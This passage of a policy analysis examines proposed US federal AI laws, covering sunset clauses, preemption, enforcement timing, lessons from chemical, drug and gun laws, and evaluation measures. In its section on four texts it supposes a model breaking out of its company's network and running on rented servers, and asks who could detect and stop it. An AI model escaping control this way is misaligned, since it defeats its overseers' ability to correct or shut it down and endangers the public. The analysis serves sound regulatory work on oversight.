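Under the June draft, developers' federal duties and the freeze that shields them from state law would expire on the same day. This is a merit of the design, because neither side would get everything it wanted from a deadlock. But the duties and the freeze have separate expiry clauses, so a later Congress could renew the freeze in a spending bill and let the audits lapse. Adding a sentence that ends the freeze whenever the federal duties lapse would make this harder, because a later Congress would have to delete that sentence openly.

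The July bill from the U.S. House of Representatives has no expiry date for its duties or its preemption. Only its emergency orders lapse, after 45 or 90 days. When the sponsors narrowed the preemption to three subjects, they also made it permanent. If the June draft had become law in 2027 and lapsed on schedule, a state could have passed a stricter audit law in 2031, which it could not do under the July bill.

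In a summary of the July bill, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) describes this preemption as matched to the functions that the federal law occupies. By that reasoning, preemption should end if the federal functions do, but the bill's text doesn't provide for this. The lack of an expiry would do much less harm under Trahan's November revision, because more protective state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast.

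The July bill has review clauses instead of an end date. For example, the Under Secretary of Commerce must review the rules for safety plans every year. These reviews can improve the regulations, but none of them requires Congress to vote. If Congress did nothing, the whole bill would stay in force, including mistakes such as compute thresholds that officials can raise but never lower.

The testing programme in Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would last longer, ending after seven years unless Congress renewed it, according to Biometric Update. If the expiry clause ended the programme but not the ban on deploying a model without taking part, developers would have to join a programme that no longer existed. A court would probably hold that the ban had lapsed too, since Congress is unlikely to have meant to outlaw every new model by failing to renew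 the programme. But a rival or a state official could argue that the ban still applied, and naming both provisions in the expiry clause would settle the question.

### How much of its life a law spends in force

A law's stated life overstates the time in which it binds anyone. If the law lasts T months and a duty begins in month s, then

share of life in which the duty binds = (T − s) ÷ T

| Example | Life (T) | Duty begins (s) | Share |
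|---|---|---|---|
| June draft: safety plans and audits | 36 months | Month 12 | 67% |
| Three-year law with assessments from the start of year three | 36 months | Month 24 | 33% |
| July bill's first IVO report, if the June expiry date had stayed | 36 months | Month 30 | 17% |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act: testing programme | 84 months | Month 3 | 96% |

If the first IVO licence under the July bill came in month 12, assessments would start by month 24 and the first report could arrive in month 30. A three-year expiry date would then have left one year for assessments and six months to act on the findings. If the licence had come 12 months later, the hiring deadline would have fallen on the day the law expired. The expiry date would have fitted badly with the new timetable, though the sponsors may have had other reasons for dropping it.

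Daily fines also deter less as the law nears expiry. In the earlier example, the expected fine for a skipped test exceeds the developer's gain only after 125 days. A violation can't continue after the duty lapses, so a developer would gain by skipping the test for any model released in the law's last 125 days, even though a court could still impose the fine later. The June draft's duties would bind for two years but deter this breach for only about 20 months. A fixed fine for each breach would not shrink as expiry approached.

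### Staff, investigations and lawsuits

A regulator that expires after three years will struggle to recruit. Under the June draft, Commerce would have 60 days to establish the centre and three more months to appoint its director. A specialist who joined in month nine would have 27 months of guaranteed work. High pay would help, and some laboratory employees might like a two-year posting. But people who planned to return to a laboratory in 2030 would have a reason to avoid offending potential employers in 2029.

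Investigations are also slow. The Securities and Exchange Commission has typically taken about two years from opening an investigation to filing a case. At that pace, an investigation that the centre opened on the day the duties took effect would be ready for court in the month the law expired. The Attorney General could still collect a fine, but an injunction ordering the company to follow its safety plan would have no purpose.

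Developers would know when the rules expire and could try to delay enforcement until then. If a company challenged two-year audit rules and a judge suspended them for a year, the rules would apply for only half their term, even if the company eventually lost. A short term can also discourage lawsuits, since a company may accept two years of audits that it would fight if they were permanent. This is most likely when the duties are cheap to comply with, because delaying expensive duties benefits the company more than the government.

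Officials who need Congress to renew their powers also have to consider how their cases will look to its members. Some would want a few clear successes to present, while others would avoid suing a company with friends on the committee that writes the renewal bill.

### Chemical plants without inspectors

The 2006 programme for securing dangerous chemical plants began with the same three-year limit as the June draft. The Department of Homeland Security was slow to staff the programme and approved the first plant security plan only in September 2012. If Congress had not extended the programme, it would have expired in 2009, before the department had approved any plans.

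Congress repeatedly extended the programme, the last time until July 2023. That month the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it again. The Senate could pass the bill quickly only if nobody objected. Senator Rand Paul objected, and the programme's authority ended on 28 July.

About 3,200 high-risk facilities no longer had to follow their security plans, and the department lost its authority to check people with access to dangerous chemicals against the terrorist watch list. Before the expiry, the department had carried out roughly 160 inspections a month, and more than a third of its inspections had found at least one security gap. Two years after the expiry, Congress still had not restored the programme.

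The plants kept their fences and alarms when the programme expired, and the industry's main trade association wanted it back. Companies that have already paid for protection will often maintain it for a while. But a plant that started storing a dangerous chemical in 2024 had no duty to tell the department, and a plant that let its guards go would face no penalty. Nobody can say how far security has declined, because inspectors no longer visit to measure it.

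The House vote is the most worrying part of this history for an AI law, because near-unanimous support in one chamber and the backing of the regulated industry were not enough to secure a renewal.

### A law that companies wanted to keep

By contrast, the expiry of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 hurts companies, because the law protects them from certain lawsuits and antitrust claims when they share information about cyberattacks with each other or the government. Industry support still did not guarantee its renewal.

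The law's ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025, just before a federal government shutdown, and it lapsed for about six weeks. Congress revived it until 30 January 2026 and later extended it to the end of September 2026. Roll Call reported in June 2026 that political objections to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency were helping to hold up a long-term renewal. Paul, who by then chaired the responsible Senate committee, had wanted new limits on the agency's work on online speech. The June AI draft, which also had an expiry date, would have extended the law through fiscal year 2035.

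The short renewals did some damage even while the law was in force, because a company setting up a system to share threat data needs to know whether its legal protection will last longer than a few months. It is hard to establish how much sharing fell, since much of it is private.

This history weakens the idea that tying audits to preemption would ensure their renewal. Developers would want to keep the freeze on state laws, but one determined committee chair with an unrelated demand could still let the whole package lapse.

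The 2015 law handles its own expiry well, because its protections continue for information that companies shared before the expiry date. The June AI draft has no equivalent for auditors or for the confidential reports that developers would send to the government.

### What evaluators could learn from the assault-weapons ban

In September 1994 Congress imposed a ten-year ban on the manufacture and sale of certain semi-automatic weapons and of magazines holding more than ten rounds. People could keep and resell anything made before the ban. Americans already owned about 1.5 million of the weapons and nearly 25 million guns with large magazines, and importers brought in almost 4.8 million more pre-ban magazines between 1995 and 2000.

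Congress ordered a study of the ban within 30 months, but the researchers who finished it in 1997 had little more than a year of useful data. *An Updated Assessment of the Federal Assault Weapons Ban* (2004) was a longer study, led by the criminologist Christopher Koper for the Justice Department's research institute. It found that the banned weapons' share of the guns used in crime had fallen by between 17 and 72 per cent in the places it examined. But those weapons had accounted for at most about 8 per cent of gun crimes before the ban. Large magazines were far more common in crime, and their use had not clearly declined, because so many remained from before the ban. Koper concluded that it was too early to judge definitively how the ban had affected gun violence.

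The ban expired that September. Virginia police data that the Washington Post later analysed suggest the ban may have begun to work just as it ended. The share of recovered guns with large magazines fell to about a tenth by 2004, then rose to about a fifth by 2010. One state's figures are weak evidence, but they fit Koper's expectation that the effects would be gradual.

When supporters asked for the ban to be renewed, they could not point to a clear success, and opponents could say it had failed. The Senate still voted 52 to 47 in March 2004 to add an extension to another gun bill. It then defeated that bill 90 to 8, and the House never voted on an extension.

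AI models go out of use much faster than rifles, so an exemption for existing models would hide a law's effects for less time, but three years is also much shorter than ten. If the June draft had become law on 1 January 2027, the centre's first report on incidents and gaps in its powers would have been due on the day the safety-plan duty began. The next, in January 2029, would have covered one year of safety plans and perhaps two rounds of audits, and the third would have been due on the day the law expired.

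### The argument for temporary laws

In *Temporary Legislation* (2007), the legal scholar Jacob Gersen argued that legislators should normally prefer a temporary law when responding to a newly recognised risk, because they know little at first, may overreact to a recent disaster, and can use better information when the law comes up for renewal. His argument applies well to AI, where a rule written in 2027 for models that take 10²⁶ operations to train may make little sense by 2030.

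Uncertainty is a good reason to review a law. Whether the law should lapse if legislators fail to act depends on which would do more harm, ending it wrongly or keeping it wrongly. A requirement to tell job applicants that a company used AI to screen them could lapse for a year with little harm. A lapse in inspections for biological dangers could do much more harm, and models will probably be more capable on the expiry date than they were when Congress chose it.

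It is harder to ensure that legislators learn from a temporary law. In *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014), the legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás distinguished sunset clauses from experimental laws, which try out a rule on a limited group or area so that officials can compare results. She defended both as ways to regulate new technology, but stressed that both need proper evaluation. Without it, legislators renew or drop a law for reasons that have little to do with how it worked.

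The best American example of an expiry date helping lawmakers learn is the government's bulk collection of telephone records, which relied on a provision of the 2001 Patriot Act due to expire on 1 June 2015. Congress missed the deadline by a day, then passed a law that ended bulk collection. The decisive information had come from Edward Snowden's leaks two years earlier, not from a planned review. But the deadline mattered because supporters of the programme could not preserve it by doing nothing.

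Temporary laws may also pass more easily. The House approved the assault-weapons ban by 216 votes to 214, so if the time limit persuaded even two members to vote yes, the bill passed because of it. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The June AI draft proposed a three-year limit instead, which Broadband Breakfast describes, together with the new audits, as an effort to make a freeze politically workable. Broadband Breakfast also reports that in a June letter, 203 state lawmakers opposed even a three-year freeze.

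Whether easier passage is worth the price depends on the chance of renewal. Suppose a permanent bill has a 20 per cent chance of passing, and a three-year version has a 60 per cent chance. Duties start after one year in both. Over ten years, the permanent bill is worth 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 expected years of enforcement. If r is the chance that Congress renews the temporary law for the other seven years, that version is worth

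0.6 × (2 + 7r)

Accepting a sunset clause is the better choice when r is above about 14 per cent. If the permanent bill's chance of passing were 40 per cent, r would have to exceed 57 per cent. The clause is therefore a good trade for a bill that would otherwise almost certainly fail, but a poor one if the bill is already close to a majority.

### Bargaining over renewal

Each expiry date starts another negotiation, often over something unrelated. In 2017 the Texas Medical Board, which licenses the state's doctors, was due to be abolished unless the legislature renewed it. Dan Patrick, who presided over the state Senate, held back the renewal to force a special session on other issues, including which bathrooms transgender people could use. The legislature renewed the board during that session. An AI regulator with an expiry date would give politicians the same leverage on unrelated issues.

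Renewals also give companies repeated reasons to lobby. Congress created a tax credit for research in 1981 and extended it about 16 times before making it permanent in 2015. The legal scholar Rebecca Kysar argued in *The Sun Also Rises* (2006) that expiring tax provisions help politicians extract contributions from the businesses that depend on them. A company should in principle spend less lobbying for a benefit that lasts three years than for a permanent one, so total lobbying spending need not rise. But safety groups have less money than developers and would find it harder to lobby again every few years.

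The two sides to the original bargain also cannot promise how a later legislature will vote. Obernolte and Trahan wrote their draft in a Congress with Republican majorities, and Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won both chambers five months later. If the draft had become law at the start of 2027, the decision on renewal would have fallen mainly to the Congress elected in November 2028. A developer that accepted audits in return for uniform rules, or a state that accepted a freeze in return for audits, would be relying on legislators who had not agreed to either exchange.

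### Better ways to end a law

Staggered expiry dates reduce the damage from one missed vote. Congress could let the preemption of state law expire after three years and the federal duties after seven. States would then regain their powers before any federal rule disappeared, and companies that wanted uniform rules would have to ask for renewal while the audits were still running. Developers would resist this, because they would have federal duties for four years without protection from state law. In return, Congress could offer them a concession such as permanent acceptance of federally licensed audits in every state.

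The expiry period could also start later, when the first IVO licence is issued. An audit duty that expired five years after that date would last equally long whether the Under Secretary acted quickly or slowly, and developers would gain no permanent advantage from a delay.

A law can instead continue unless legislators vote to end it. The EU AI Act takes this approach to the Commission's power to amend certain parts of the Act, including the 10²⁵ compute threshold. The power lasts five years from August 2024 and then renews for another five unless the European Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the end. If legislators are deadlocked, the Commission therefore keeps the power. Nine months before the period ends, the Commission must report on how it has used the power, so that legislators have the evidence before they decide.

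Legislators may never look again at a law that continues automatically. Congress addressed this problem when the United States joined the World Trade Organization in 1995. American membership continues by default, but every five years members of Congress can use a special procedure to force a vote on leaving. The House rejected withdrawal by 363 votes to 56 in 2000 and by 338 to 86 in 2005. An AI law with the same procedure would guarantee opponents a vote without letting a single senator end the inspections.

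If sponsors must accept a true expiry date, the evaluation needs enough time to produce results. An independent body such as the Government Accountability Office could begin collecting data before the duties start, and report after at least two years of enforcement and a year before the law ends. The June draft's timetable would make this impossible, because the duties would bind for only two years. The law would need to last at least four years for the evaluation to be useful.

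The expiry clause also has to protect unfinished cases. When three surveillance powers in the Patriot Act lapsed in March 2020, the FBI could still use them in investigations that had already begun, because Congress had written that exception into the law. An AI bill could include the same exception, so that the government could still demand records about any breach before the expiry date. The bill should also require developers to keep their audit files for the five years in which the government can sue, and preserve auditors' immunity for work done while the law was in force.

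## How to judge a compromise as a whole

Legislators vote on a bill with all its concessions at once, and counting the concessions is a poor guide to how well officials could enforce it. Six questions, asked in this order, help to find the concessions that matter:

1. What happens without the bill? State laws and existing federal powers continue if it fails, so the fair comparison is with them and not with an ideal law.
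2. Which step of enforcement does the concession remove? It may change who the law covers, whether a duty binds, how officials learn of a breach, whether they can act, or whether the sanction matters to the company.
3. Does another provision do the same job? Giving up routine audits costs less if officials can subpoena test logs.
4. Who can reverse the concession, and what happens if nobody acts? An agency can sometimes correct a mistake by regulation within a year, while Congress may take decades.
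5. How does it combine with the other concessions?
6. What did it buy? The answer may be votes, a better chance in court, or lower costs for companies and the regulator.

Two concessions can do more damage together than their separate effects suggest, especially if each removes a way of detecting the same breaches. Suppose audits would expose 40 per cent of skipped tests, and protected employees would independently report 20 per cent. Officials would learn of 52 per cent (1 − 0.6 × 0.8). If the sponsor dropped the protection and employees stopped reporting as a result, the figure would fall by only 12 points, because audits would catch many of the same breaches. If the audits had already been dropped, it would fall by 20 points, to zero. A legislator who has given up the audits should therefore demand more in return for giving up whistleblower protection.

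A rough formula helps with the price. Let v be how much the original bill would improve on having no bill, and a its chance of passing. Let w and b be the same two figures for the weakened bill. The concession is worth making when

b × w > a × v

If a compromise raises a bill's chance of passing from 20 to 50 per cent, it is worth making as long as it gives up less than 60 per cent of the bill's value. But a weakened bill can be worse than no bill, and then a better chance of passing makes matters worse. Bullock judged the June draft to be worse than no bill because of its sweeping preemption.

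Concessions that protect a bill in court can do little harm to enforcement. A warrant requirement may delay an inspection by a few days, but it can keep a court from striking down the right to inspect.

### An escaped model under four texts

Suppose a Californian company has earned $200 million and spent $2 billion on AI over the past three years. It has trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations but has not released it, and uses it only to write its own software. During this ordinary work, the model breaks out of the company's network and starts running on rented servers elsewhere. Nobody has been hurt so far. The table assumes that each text has become law and that its duties have started.

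| Text | Is the company covered? | Who learns of the escape, and when | Who can act, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new federal law | Yes, by California's basic duties | Possibly nobody, because the escape injured no one | Commerce, perhaps, through export controls. **Unclear:** whether they reach a model that only its developer uses |
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | Only if revenue last calendar year was above $50 million. **Unclear** from a three-year total | Commerce's AI centre, within 15 days | Nobody can order a stop under the draft |
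| FRONTIER Act (July) | Yes, as a large developer. **Unclear:** whether an unreleased model is "used in" commerce | The Under Secretary, within 72 hours | Secretary of Commerce, at once, if the risk is catastrophic and imminent |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No. **Unclear:** whether Homeland Security could add the company by rule | Nobody; within 15 days if the company were covered | Nobody; Homeland Security, at once, if the company were covered |
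| Anthropic's draft | **Unclear:** depends on spending in a single year | Commerce, if the company is covered | A federal judge, after a petition from Commerce |

Of the four texts, only the FRONTIER Act would probably both cover the company and let an official stop it from using the model. The company's revenue and spending put it in the large tier, so it would also have a safety plan and an auditor. But it is too small to need an IVO, so no outsider would have to alert the Secretary.

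The main doubt comes from the definition of a foundation model in the U.S. House of Representatives text, which covers only models "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce", a condition the June draft lacks. In *Jones v. United States* (2000), the Supreme Court read similar words narrowly and held that a federal arson law did not cover an ordinary private home. A court would probably find that the bill covers a model that writes a company's software, because the model is in active commercial use and the bill repeatedly mentions internal use. The government would have a harder case if the model escaped before the company started using it. Adding "or developed" to the definition would remove the doubt.

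The Secretary would also need at least a preliminary finding that the escape presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A 72-hour report doesn't have to describe what the escaped model can do, so the Secretary might know that the model had escaped without knowing whether it was dangerous.

The company's revenue matters most under the June draft. Revenue of $40 million, $60 million and $100 million in successive years would bring it under the law, while the same figures in reverse order would not. Even if covered, it would not need a safety plan or auditor, because those duties start at $500 million in annual revenue. The Attorney General could sue over a missing incident report but could not use the draft to make the company switch off the model.

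The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) contains stronger investigative powers than the FRONTIER Act. Homeland Security could subpoena documents, take sworn testimony and inspect a site to check that a company had obeyed an order. It could also impose fines without the Justice Department. A company could ask Homeland Security to reconsider an order, but the order would stand if it did not answer within five days. None of this would help in this case, because the company has no outside users for the model and earns nothing from it.

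Homeland Security might be able to fix that. The bill requires it to "update by rule" the definitions of covered companies and technology within 90 days and every year afterwards, and to consider the need to cover companies whose work could advance AI abilities relevant to national security. But a court might not accept a rule that dropped the revenue test. In *MCI v. AT&T* (1994), the Supreme Court held that an agency's power to "modify" a requirement allowed only moderate changes, and a company could argue that the power to "update" is just as limited.

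Anthropic's draft takes its thresholds from a policy framework the company published in June. According to Baker Botts, the framework covers developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue is above $500 million or whose yearly AI research spending is above $1 billion. A company that spent $2 billion evenly over two or more years would not meet the spending threshold, but one that spent $1.2 billion of it last year would. Commerce would then have to persuade a judge, and the company could keep using the model in the meantime.

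All four texts target the developer, so they would do little about the copy on the rented servers. A FRONTIER Act order restricts "a frontier developer's development, deployment, or internal use", and binds the server company only if it knowingly acts together with the developer. The FBI could seek a warrant, as it did in 2021 to remove malicious code from hundreds of hacked Microsoft email servers, but it would have to find the copy first. Both Obernolte–Trahan texts require the developer to report the escape to law enforcement within 24 hours, but only if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) argues that it remains dangerously unclear what a kill switch would shut off, who may use it, and when. An emergency clause should let officials order anyone hosting an escaped copy to shut it down and keep the evidence.

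The method also helps sponsors decide which gap to fix first. The Kill Switch Act's $500 million revenue threshold spares small companies a significant cost. The requirement that the system be available to outsiders seems to achieve very little, since a company that keeps a powerful model to itself also needs a way to shut it down. Sponsors should drop that requirement before the revenue threshold. According to Broadband Breakfast, Lieu wants the bill passed before this Congress ends, so there is little time for amendments. If it passed unamended, a company that keeps its model to itself would stay outside the law unless Homeland Security chose to act.

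### Is a weak law better than none?

Bullock makes the most careful case for starting with an imperfect federal law. His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI may have extremely serious consequences for national security within ten years, and possibly within two.
2. If it does, the country may need serious regulation.
3. The federal government will almost certainly have to do this work, because it has far more expertise and money than any state, and because only it can realistically be trusted with complex national security projects.
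4. An agency cannot build the necessary expertise in days or even months.
5. Congress should therefore start building it as soon as possible.

The events of 2026 make the first two premises hard to reject. The fourth fits the record of the chemical plant programme, which took almost six years to approve its first security plan. The third is easier to dispute, since a capable government may still be unwilling to act. Bullock concedes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally signalled scepticism about AI safety, but answers that a statute would still give officials better legal powers if a later shock changed their minds.

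The conclusion supports building an expert office more than it supports any particular bill. The July FRONTIER Act does less to build one than the draft it replaced, because it dropped the draft's funding for the federal AI centre. According to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, the draft would also have let the centre collect fees from auditors and large developers. The July bill provides only a registration fee, which must match the cost of running the register. Congress could fund the centre without passing either bill.

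Bullock worried most that the June draft might lock in a framework that was good for 2026 but inadequate later. States have found AI laws much easier to pass than Congress has, so a freeze on state laws would stop the legislatures most likely to respond to new dangers. He thought the lock-in could last indefinitely, which may overstate the risk, because the freeze would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it. The July bill's narrower preemption has no expiry date, but it is close to a compromise Bullock had called very reasonable, in which federal rules displace only the state rules they replace.

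He also warned against rejecting the draft out of hand. He expects that, without a statute, the executive branch will keep handling dangerous models case by case, on doubtful legal authority and increasingly as a matter of national security, as it did in June. Rejecting a weak law may therefore still leave some enforcement, but with few rules for the officials who carry it out.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether a weak law makes a strong one less likely. Let m be the chance that Congress later passes the strong law if it passes nothing now, and k the same chance if it passes the weak law first. With v and w as before, the weak law is the better choice when

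w + k × (v − w) > m × v

If the weak law is worth 30 per cent of the strong one (w), and the strong one has a 50 per cent chance of passing if the weak one is rejected (m), the weak law is worth passing as long as it leaves the strong one a chance above about 29 per cent (k). A weak law can therefore be worth passing even if it considerably reduces the chance of a strong one. The formula leaves out any harm that the weak law prevents in the meantime, and counting that harm would strengthen the case for passing it. If the weak law is worse than no law, so that w is negative, the case mostly disappears.

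Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, in effect argues that k is high for the July FRONTIER Act. The bill contains few technical standards and leaves the methods to licensed assessors, so he expects it to survive changes in the technology. A later Congress could rewrite the thresholds without changing the rest. The idea comes from a 2023 proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark, in which the government sets goals and private regulators compete to meet them. King wants Congress to fix the revenue condition and let officials lower the compute threshold, but he urges the House to advance the bill.

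Some safety advocates think Congress can now pass stronger bills. Bullock said in October that politics had shifted towards safety since July and that new bills should go further than FRONTIER, in a comment quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. The November election results probably raised m again, though the President can still veto a stronger bill. Mowshowitz doubted that Anthropic's draft would make people safer than doing nothing. He saw it as an attempt to preempt important state laws during the last weeks of a Republican Congress.

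Anthropic's Anthony Cimino defended the draft as a translation of the company's published ideas that didn't include everything it wanted in law. He said some members of Congress would be reluctant to pass any bill that did not constrain state or federal regulation. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz replied that people normally circulate a bill to state what they are asking for. This is a strong objection, because a company that puts its concessions into the opening offer gets nothing for them, and the other side may ask for more. As Bullock acknowledged, the court-first procedure might still be a sensible protection against a hostile administration, but that would justify it on its merits rather than as a concession to win votes.

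The June draft's broad preemption was also supposed to win support, but it won surprisingly little. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported that many observers expected the draft to fail because of opposition from some in industry as well as members of Congress.

Free-market critics have their own reason to think a weak law could be worse than none. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, warns of a "false baseline of safety". He expects companies to meet the government's standard and stop there, when without it they might have competed to be safer. He also doubts that officials could use a shutdown power quickly enough to stop a cyber intrusion.

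The FRONTIER Act partly supports the first worry. It punishes a developer for breaking its own safety plan, so a cautious lawyer would advise the company to promise less. The Under Secretary's minimum requirements for plans would limit this only if they were demanding. Thierer's argument is weaker where competition pushes companies to launch early, because customers can't easily see which developer skipped a test. The argument is also stronger against vague minimum standards than against emergency orders, which set no routine standard for a company to aim at.

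### What happened to two weak laws

People who favour passing a modest law first often cite American drug law. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 banned adulterated and mislabelled medicines but let companies sell a new drug without testing it. In 1911 the Supreme Court held that the Act did not forbid false claims about what a medicine could cure. Congress banned such claims the next year, but only where the government could prove an intent to defraud.

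In 1937 a Tennessee company dissolved a new antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poison, and sold it as Elixir Sulfanilamide. More than 100 people died, many of them children. No law required the company to test it. The Food and Drug Administration could seize the medicine only because "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not. A stronger bill, stuck in Congress since 1933, passed in 1938 and required companies to show that new drugs were safe. In 1962, after thalidomide, Congress ended automatic approval and also required evidence that drugs worked.

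The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 is the counterexample. It left about 62,000 existing chemicals on the market without a safety review. To restrict one, the Environmental Protection Agency had to show an unreasonable risk and choose the least burdensome remedy. It often needed evidence of a possible risk before it could demand the tests that would reveal one. In 1989, after ten years of work, the agency banned most uses of asbestos, but a federal appeals court overturned most of the ban in 1991. For the next 25 years, the agency did not try to use its power to restrict chemicals to ban another existing one. Congress added programmes on particular hazards, such as lead, but did not fix the law's main provisions until 2016.

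The contrast between the drug and chemicals laws is less sharp than it first appears, because the first major repair took 32 years for drugs and 40 for chemicals. Either delay would be far too long for AI. Still, Congress strengthened drug law twice in the time it took to repair the chemicals law once, and several differences help explain why.

The elixir killed people within days, and doctors could trace the deaths to one product, whereas a chemical may cause cancer decades later in people who were exposed to many others. The drug regulators also had inspectors and a growing collection of cases. In 1933 they exhibited dangerous products that the 1906 law let companies sell, and reporters called the exhibition the "Chamber of Horrors". The chemicals law made comparable evidence much harder to collect.

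Pressure from the states helped to repair the chemicals law. Many states had begun to restrict chemicals on their own, and the industry's main trade association supported reform partly because it wanted uniform rules. Broad preemption in 1976 could have removed that pressure. This history supports Bullock's view that preemption, more than weakness alone, makes a law hard to change.

AI disasters could resemble the elixir more than slow chemical poisoning, since a cyberattack is visible at once and investigators can sometimes trace it to a model. But a law that improves only after many people have died is a poor safeguard against a technology that could kill far more than 100 at a time. A starting law should therefore produce evidence of its gaps before a disaster happens. The draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have required the federal centre to tell Congress every year which legal powers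 it lacked. The July bill dropped that duty, and restoring it would be one of the easiest improvements to make.

Two cases are too few to settle the dispute, and people cite these two because the contrast is neat. A fair test would need many weak laws, including forgotten ones. We also can't tell from either case what would have happened without a first law. After the elixir deaths, Congress might have written a strong drug law from scratch, or it might have lacked the experts to draft one. We can use the cases to identify what helps a law improve, but not to estimate k or m.

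### Evidence after a law takes effect

Supporters and critics could settle some of their disagreements by agreeing in advance on what to measure.

| Measure | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections made, and how officials chose them | Whether anyone is looking | Quick checks of paperwork raise the total |
| Breaches found per random check | How common breaches are | A small sample can miss them all |
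| Days from finding a fault to correcting it | Whether findings change what companies do | Officials can close the easy cases first |
| Specialists in post, and how long they stay | Whether the office can do its work | Staff may lack access or security clearance |

The number of enforcement cases is easy to publish but hard to interpret, because it depends on both how often developers break the law and how often officials detect it. If developers skip ten required tests a year under one law and officials detect one in ten, the result is one case. If developers skip two under another law and officials detect half, the result is also one case, though the second law is working far better. Similarly, a total of zero could mean that the regulator has deterred every breach or that it cannot detect any.

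From January 2027, for example, California must publish a yearly summary of the critical safety incidents that developers report. A low number might mean that models rarely escape control, but it might also reflect the state's narrow definition of these incidents.

Enough random checks can separate the two explanations. Suppose developers make thirty major releases in a year, and officials fully check ten chosen at random. If three of the thirty had skipped a promised test, the officials would miss all three about 28 per cent of the time, so one year without a detected breach would be weak evidence of compliance. If breaches continued at the same rate, the chance of detecting none for three years in a row would be about 2 per cent.

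Officials can also count how often an outsider discovers an incident before the developer reports it. Hugging Face published its account of the July break-in before OpenAI did, and a pattern of such cases would suggest that self-reporting was failing. But a rise in reported breaches can be a good sign in the first years if it comes from better detection.

Time to correction is probably the most useful measure, because it shows whether a finding has any effect. It should always be measured from when an auditor or official first records the fault to when someone other than the developer confirms the repair. Regulators should also publish the age of unresolved faults, since an average that covers only closed cases leaves out the worst ones.

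The July bill requires yearly summaries of incidents and regular reports on emergency orders and the market for assessors. It does not require figures on breaches found, the time taken to correct them, or the Under Secretary's staff. Congress should ask for those from the first year, since without early figures it could not tell later whether anything had improved.
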